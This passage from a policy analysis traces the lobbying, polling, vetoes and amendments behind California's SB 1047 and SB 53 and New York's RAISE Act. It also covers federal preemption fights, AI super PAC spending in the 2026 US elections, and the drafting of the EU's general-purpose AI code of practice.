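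OpenAI's case was mainly about who should regulate. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state bodies enforcing the safety protocols but not to what the protocols had to contain. The bill also would not have applied where federal law preempted it or where its duties strictly conflicted with a federal contract. As evidence of federal progress, OpenAI listed three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. It described them as backing a federal safety institute, widening access to research computing and funding AI education, none of which would penalise an unsafe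 developer.

Opponents also warned that companies would leave California and that China would catch up. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that developers could escape the law by moving, because the bill didn't require them to have any link to the state and courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. Wiener said the bill would also cover developers located elsewhere. The text has no rule about location, so a court would have had to decide. Andreessen Horowitz also thought the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening trade between states. Because of the veto, no court ruled on that claim.

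The bill's effect on rivalry with China is harder to check because it depends on how companies would have reacted. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. The bill was vetoed, but Chinese models such as DeepSeek's still took the lead among open models in 2025.

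### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Among the major developers, only Anthropic offered to support the bill in return for specific changes. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so the state should let companies write their own plans and hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It added that its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, yet many ambiguities surfaced when the company first applied the policy to a product.

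Anthropic wrote in its letter that companies honestly sceptical of a risk could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril". It presented this as a strength of the approach, but it is a weakness because the peril would also fall on everyone else, and the damage could far exceed what a company could repay.

Wiener accepted many of the requests in mid-August:

| Provision | Bill in July | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
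|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties before any harm | Large penalties possible | Only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Only for an imminent threat, though court orders remain possible |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | Plan's quality to count in judging care after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", with the plan's quality as a factor |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | No new body | Nine-member board, with rules from an existing agency |
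| Perjury | Included | Remove | Removed |
| Uniform pricing of computing power and models | Required | Remove | Removed |
| Outside audits | Required | Make optional | Required yearly from 2026 |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Remove | Kept |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Direct employees only | Includes contractors |

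The request about audits is based on how Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher whom Lovely cites, interpreted the letter. He also thought the change to penalties weakened the bill less than it seemed to, because lawyers would scare most companies into complying anyway.

Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if it got every change it asked for. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. It said the burden on companies like itself was feasible, and it welcomed a rule that would stop rivals from misdescribing their safety practices. This position fits either motive that Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested, concern for public safety or a wish to impose costs on rivals.

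The concessions won over few other opponents. In a letter of 19 August, members of Congress acknowledged the amendments but still found substantial problems with the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The Chamber's coalition said the amendments made only marginal changes. The assembly still passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the senate passed the final version by 30 to 9, according to the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

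### Polls for both sides

Supporters and opponents each cited polls that showed Californians on their side. In July the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". Its question included supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' claims that the bill was fearmongering, would drive companies out of the state and would hit small and open-source developers hardest. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59 percent in favour, 20 percent against and 22 percent unsure.

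In August the Chamber's own poll found 28 percent in favour of the bill and 46 percent against. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (sl8, 2024) reposted the question on an online forum. In it, the Chamber told respondents that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave, taking jobs with them. It gave no argument for the bill. The size of the fines was roughly right for repeat violations, but a startup could face them only after spending more than $100 million on computing power, or $10 million on fine-tuning.

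Between these two polls, support fell by 31 percentage points and opposition rose by 26. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, because people who know little about a bill rely on the question's description of it. The samples and dates also differed, but it is hard to think of an event that summer that would have changed so many minds.

The fairest poll was one whose wording AIPI's director worked out with Dean Ball, a research fellow who was sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that more than six in ten voters supported the bill. A USC poll found 56.9 percent for the bill and 14.7 percent against, with more than a quarter having no view. The *California Likely Voter Survey* found the highest support, with 77 percent in favour of a proposal to regulate AI safety.

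Support for the bill therefore held up when voters heard a fair version of the arguments against it. The public's views on its details are less certain. AIPI's *Poll* of 1,000 voters in August reported that 65 percent supported the bill as written and that voters disagreed with Anthropic's changes, but few people could have had a settled opinion on the powers of a Frontier Model Division. The Chamber's poll also found that 51 percent thought the federal government was the best place to set AI safety policy, while 25 percent chose the states.

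### The veto

The legislature had not overridden a governor's veto since 1979, so opponents who had lost in both chambers needed to persuade only the governor. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected two of their arguments. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

He objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting or for critical decisions. The Chamber had made the same complaint about size in a letter three weeks earlier. The letter may have influenced him, but the similarity doesn't prove it, since researchers had debated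 size thresholds for months.

The bill's text partly supports Newsom, because the agency could never have lowered the $100 million floor to cover a cheap but dangerous model. But his argument favors a broader law and gives no reason to think that having no law was safer. He also signed SB 53 despite this objection, though it too selects models by the computing power used to train them.

### SB 53

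After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener based SB 53 on that advice. The law mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and tell the truth about it, but the state does not judge whether the plan is good enough.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
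|---|---|---|
| Models and companies | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow; must meet a standard of reasonable care | Publish and follow; must cover set topics |
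| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; publish a report at release |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly | Not required |
| Risks from internal use | Same duties as for release | Confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
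| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees with safety responsibilities |
| Highest civil penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 included several changes that Anthropic had requested unsuccessfully in 2024, including the 15-day deadline, the end of the cloud checks and the removal of contractors from whistleblower protection. The bill was weakened further in the legislature. In July 2025, according to the California State Assembly (2025), it still protected contractors, and that summer's version would have required outside audits from 2030. The final concessions, listed in a later Assembly analysis, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed the protection for contractors, kept companies' assessments of internal use out of public view and barred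 cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models. The largest fine for a violation equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

Industry opposition was weaker to SB 53, which imposed lighter duties than SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet had all asked for a veto of SB 1047, but they opposed SB 53 only if lawmakers refused to amend it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed. After SB 53 passed, Meta called it a step in the right direction. OpenAI asked Newsom to count developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

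Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. This description of SB 1047 is harsher than what Anthropic said at the time, when it praised the amended bill for leaving the details of safety plans to companies.

### OpenAI's demands to non-profits

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that August with a subpoena from OpenAI ordering him to hand over documents. Calvin said the company wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was a sponsor of SB 53, which was still before the legislature when the subpoena arrived. At least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas.

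Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to change its corporate structure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, and that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to fit the bill with other standards. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode.

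The lawsuit explains why OpenAI would ask about Musk, but it explains less well why the company would demand documents about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the episode did not seem great. Whatever the motive, a company with a large legal department can issue a subpoena at little expense, while a group with a handful of staff may have to divert time and money from the bill it is working on to respond.

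### Since SB 53 took effect

Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law came into force. The first public dispute followed in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had also subpoenaed, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. The group said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework promised for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying its framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

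The dispute was over what OpenAI had promised, because SB 53 enforces whatever plan a company writes for itself. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by making fewer or vaguer promises. SB 1047 would have limited this tactic by imposing a duty of reasonable care. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so the Midas Project could publicise its allegation but not sue over it. Outsiders also have little information, since incident reports are confidential and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

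OpenAI has become less hostile to state law. In 2024 it wanted frontier safety left to the federal government, and in 2025 it asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. In September 2026 it backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent verification of AI systems and standards for AI auditors. Its letter against SB 1047 did not mention that bill's audits, so it has more clearly changed its position on state regulation than on auditing. OpenAI may expect states to regulate whatever it does, and see more to gain from shaping their rules than from opposing them all. It may also have come to think outside checks are necessary. How it acts when legislators settle the auditors' powers and the penalties would be better evidence of its motives than the endorsement.

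## New York, Congress and the 2026 elections

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, about three months before California enacted SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it. The bill had more in common with the one Newsom vetoed than with SB 53, but New York's governor later had most of it replaced with wording from SB 53. Meanwhile, technology companies were asking the federal government to override state AI laws, and people on both sides raised tens of millions of dollars for the 2026 elections.

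### What the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Before deploying such a model, a company had to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place against "critical harm". The act defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human involvement.

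The most demanding duty was a ban on deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have covered a company's own use of a model, even one never released to the public, except for purposes such as training and testing. The Attorney General could have sought court orders and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require outside audits.

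Within days, trade groups asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, wrote for the trade association NetChoice that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and put liability on the wrong people. CCIA (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the bill would hold developers responsible for what others did with their tools. That is an overstatement, because the bill held a developer responsible for another person's act only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the act was foreseeable and reasonable precautions could have prevented or lessened the harm. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, feared the bill would weaken New York's position as a centre of AI work.

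The lobbying continued into the winter. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, was particularly active, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. On the other side, more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul in December asking her to sign the bill unchanged. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, publicised their letter.

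### The governor's rewrite

A New York governor can in effect ask for amendments after a bill has passed. Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). One person complained to Transformer in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that a law meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling".

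City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how legislative leaders then negotiated some of their provisions back in. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it in the new year, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026).

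| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in view | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; publish a summary of the risk assessment at release |
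| Internal use | Covered by the ban, with some exceptions | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Stolen model weights | Report if the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Report if the theft results in death or injury |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
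| Regulator | No new body | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The sponsors counted the 72-hour deadline as a victory because Hochul had proposed 15 days, as in California. But the amendments narrowed what companies must report. If someone steals a model's weights (its numerical parameters), the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody has died or been hurt. The original bill would have required a report once there was evidence that the theft had made a catastrophe more likely.

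The new revenue test excludes companies that raise billions from investors but sell little. In exchange for these losses, the legislature got a regulator with a secure budget, because the large developers must pay its costs. The office can write rules and require further disclosures, but the law gives it no explicit power to stop a release. As in California, the law mostly requires companies to keep promises they wrote themselves.

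Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The phrase "unreasonable risk" is vague, but she could have asked for a definition instead of removing the ban. Bores said some people in the industry had been claiming that no state should go further than SB 53, and Hochul's first proposal was close to SB 53. This similarity makes industry influence likely but doesn't prove it, because a governor might also want two large states to have matching rules.

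### Washington tries to displace the states

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the vote as a defeat for technology companies. An attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill also failed later that year.

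Olson's theory would predict the contrast with New York. Senators had to take a public position on a simple question, and the industry lost almost every vote. Hochul's rewrite dealt with thresholds and definitions that few voters followed, and the industry did much better there. The journalist David Dayen argued at the time that technology companies were coordinating their efforts at the state and federal levels, and that a weak New York law might make federal preemption unnecessary.

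On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. It can still make a state law expensive to keep. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI had brought against it. The lawsuits may not have been Colorado's only reason for the change. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

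In Utah, the White House intervened before HB 286 could become law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, had proposed the bill, which resembled SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and those with popular chatbots to have plans to protect children. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. A state House committee approved the bill without dissent.

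On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate, while Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) says that its sponsor, Fiefia, withdrew it. Both accounts may be right, if he withdrew the bill once the Senate would not act. He still won his party's primary in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

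### A federal law in exchange for state powers

By the summer of 2026, some members of Congress were proposing a different deal, in which states would lose powers but developers would accept binding federal duties. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) links this change in attitude to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, after which Trump's officials began to take the security risks more seriously.

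On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, ten times the maximum under New York's amended law for a repeat violation.

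In return, the draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The audit and transparency duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

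Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two industry associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Unions, consumer groups and AI safety organisations opposed its preemption clause. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the clause would make it do more harm than good. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court against other state laws.

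The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It narrowed the preemption to "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) also describes a power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying. Some critics of the June draft welcomed the new version.

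On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan released a summary that changed the clause to floor preemption, under which federal law would set a minimum and any state law that protected the public better would stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

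A federal floor would leave courts or officials to decide which laws are "more protective", which could be hard. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than a 15-day one, but a federal law with the longer deadline might cover more kinds of incident. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or provision by provision. If it compared them by provision, New York might keep its deadline but lose its definition of an incident.

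### The case for one rule

Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states. At a panel on 1 December, he cited online safety laws that require companies to verify a user's age while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. He added that small businesses suffer most from such conflicts and might withdraw from some states. Supporters of the June draft in Congress also said that a patchwork of state laws would help China overtake the United States.

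In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The total depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and CCIA used its own assumptions for both. If the gain in revenue were half as large, the total would fall to about $320 billion. The estimate concerns the federal budget, so it doesn't measure what the state laws cost developers or the harm they might prevent.

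Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These figures cover all kinds of AI legislation, and few states have laws on frontier safety. California's and New York's are so similar that a developer could meet both deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting New York's. The patchwork argument would be stronger if several states adopted conflicting tests or different standards for release. It is also more persuasive from companies that support a demanding federal law. CCIA opposed Connecticut's AI bill and unsuccessfully asked for a veto. Trahan's office published praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organisations, and CCIA was not among them.

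The states' main reply is that Congress has failed to act. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" and said that three years, the length of the proposed freeze, "is a lifetime in AI". Butler argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, which would give companies a common standard without weakening any state's law. Courts already have a rule for state requirements that directly contradict federal ones. But Fiefia conceded that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This weakens the case for frontier safety laws like his own more than the case for state laws on children's safety or fraud.

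### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI networks by announced funds, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm also backed the lobbying against the RAISE Act, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

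Public First, which began a few months later, supports candidates who want stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded Public First, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. That advocacy group ran advertisements urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

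Published figures for what the networks spent differ:

| Spending | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks, 2026 elections | $117 million | $79 million |
| New York primary, for and against Bores | About $23 million | $21.3 million |
| South Carolina Senate race, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Over $4.1 million |

The $117 million is the sum of two figures from NDTV Profit, a business news site: more than $63 million for Public First, by its own account, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. The $79 million comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and covers AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races. The $117 million may include state races, general advertising and overheads. For instance, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which a count of congressional races would leave out.

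For Bores's race, the lower figure is more reliable because Sledge took it from Federal Election Commission filings. The higher figure is the sum of about $15 million from Public First and the $8.1 million that Stan reports from Leading the Future. The two figures for South Carolina are compatible because the lower one is a minimum.

Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments. It spent at least $54 million and had just over $20 million left at the end, so a large part of the promised money may never have arrived. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group named, distanced himself from it in October.

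### The defeat of Alex Bores

In June 2026 Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan and finished second to Micah Lasher. The two networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, 42 percent of it on him.

Bores's defeat was Leading the Future's best-known success, but it is weak evidence that money defeats regulation. Public First spent far more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters chose one supporter of AI rules over another. A single race also doesn't show how Bores would have done without either network.

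The spending may have mattered more as a warning. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, had already shown how a large fund could punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward allies in both parties. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against the RAISE Act's author might decide not to write a similar bill, and that effect would not show up in election results. But the race also mobilised AI safety advocates and contributed to the loss of Brockman's second donation. Both networks then mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

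### Safe seats and close races

On 3 November Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 congressional races, or 85 percent, with two races still uncalled. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17, or 59 percent. This comparison favours Leading the Future, because the group gave money to many candidates who were almost certain to win. Competitive races are a better test. White's *Election results* counts a race as competitive if independent forecasters rate it a toss-up or as only leaning towards one party.

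White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs together won every race in which their candidate was the clear favourite, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. The difference is clearest for Fairshake, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. These counts cover only crypto money, so the AI networks' results in close races could be better or worse.

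Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state, than on any other competitive general election. The Republican it supported, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". But most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. The networks were on opposite sides of the AI question, so the national swing towards the Democrats probably explains these losses better than voters' opinions of AI money do.

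Winning candidates do not always deliver what their donors wanted. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, won and supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the group's largest beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Public First helped elect two more dependable allies, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

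### What voters were saying

NBC's exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voting takes so little effort, in Olson's account, that a large public that would not have paid for a lobbyist could still make politicians nervous. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said in a syndicated report in NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending.

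The 56 percent is poor evidence of demand for frontier safety laws. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their effects on local electricity bills, water and land. Dozens of communities voted on the same day to restrict them. Voters could also call several issues major factors, so the result does not show whether AI mattered more to them than prices, jobs or their opinion of the president. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections whatever the issues are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a more direct question earlier in the year and found that 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

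Neither super PAC network represents the public well. Both rely largely on technology money, and the syndicated report in NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI. Public First argues for rules that most people say they want, but it depends on a few wealthy donors, some of whom own part of a frontier developer. Those donors may care about the public's safety, expect stricter rules to hurt Anthropic's rivals, or both. The network's positions could change if its donors' interests did, and it has little reason to push for limits that Anthropic would oppose, even popular ones.

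The totals also leave out Elon Musk, the largest individual spender and the owner of a frontier developer. He put more than $445 million into the elections, over five times what White's tracker recorded for all AI super PACs. He has many interests besides AI, so only part of that sum could reasonably count as spending on AI policy.

### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so an AI safety law would require at least four Republican votes and then the president's signature. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future also pointed to the 60-vote requirement. The industry can no longer get a moratorium through Congress, but it may still be able to block a federal safety law or demand preemption in exchange for letting one pass.

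The state laws would remain in force while Congress argued, which gives the developers some reason to compromise. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, so new state bills are likely. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah, where lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. At the panel on 1 December, he said he was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Butler did not expect one either. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

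## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

While Congress argued about a federal law, the European Union already had a binding one, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and sets out the duties of their developers, whom it calls providers, in a few broad sentences. Thirteen independent experts then wrote a code of practice explaining how providers can carry out those duties. Although the law was already in force, companies could still influence what it would mean in practice.

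Sources give two explanations for why the Act left so much open. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators added general-purpose AI late in the process and left its provisions underspecified. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigated the code with LobbyControl, blames lobbying. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, it describes a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023 that weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code.

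### What the Act requires and what a signature adds

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have technical documentation, a policy for obeying copyright law and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. Providers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models from theft and tampering. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

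Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice*. For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. If the company kept a fifth of its revenue as profit, the fine would still be less than two months' profit, far below the five years' profit needed to deter a firm at a 2 percent risk in the earlier worked example. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has the stronger power to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

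The code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that officials will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code.

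CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates this benefit by calling it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code is obeying the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the final safety chapter, states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, expect this to take much more work, because the company has to show that its own methods are as effective as those in the code. They also predict that American courts could treat a refusal as negligence if one of the company's models later caused harm.

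### Writing the code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, ran the process. It appointed the 13 chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. They led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk, with one each on assessing it, technical safeguards against it and companies' internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

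Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included academics and representatives of model providers, companies that build products on those models, and civil society groups. A public consultation had already drawn almost 430 submissions. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that participants could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs then decided what to change.

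| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites people to take part |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting, held online |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| January 2025 | Working groups meet; more provider workshops |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| Late March 2025 | Working groups meet; fourth round of provider workshops |
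| 10 July 2025 | Final code |

The final version came almost ten weeks after the deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

### Who could speak to the drafters

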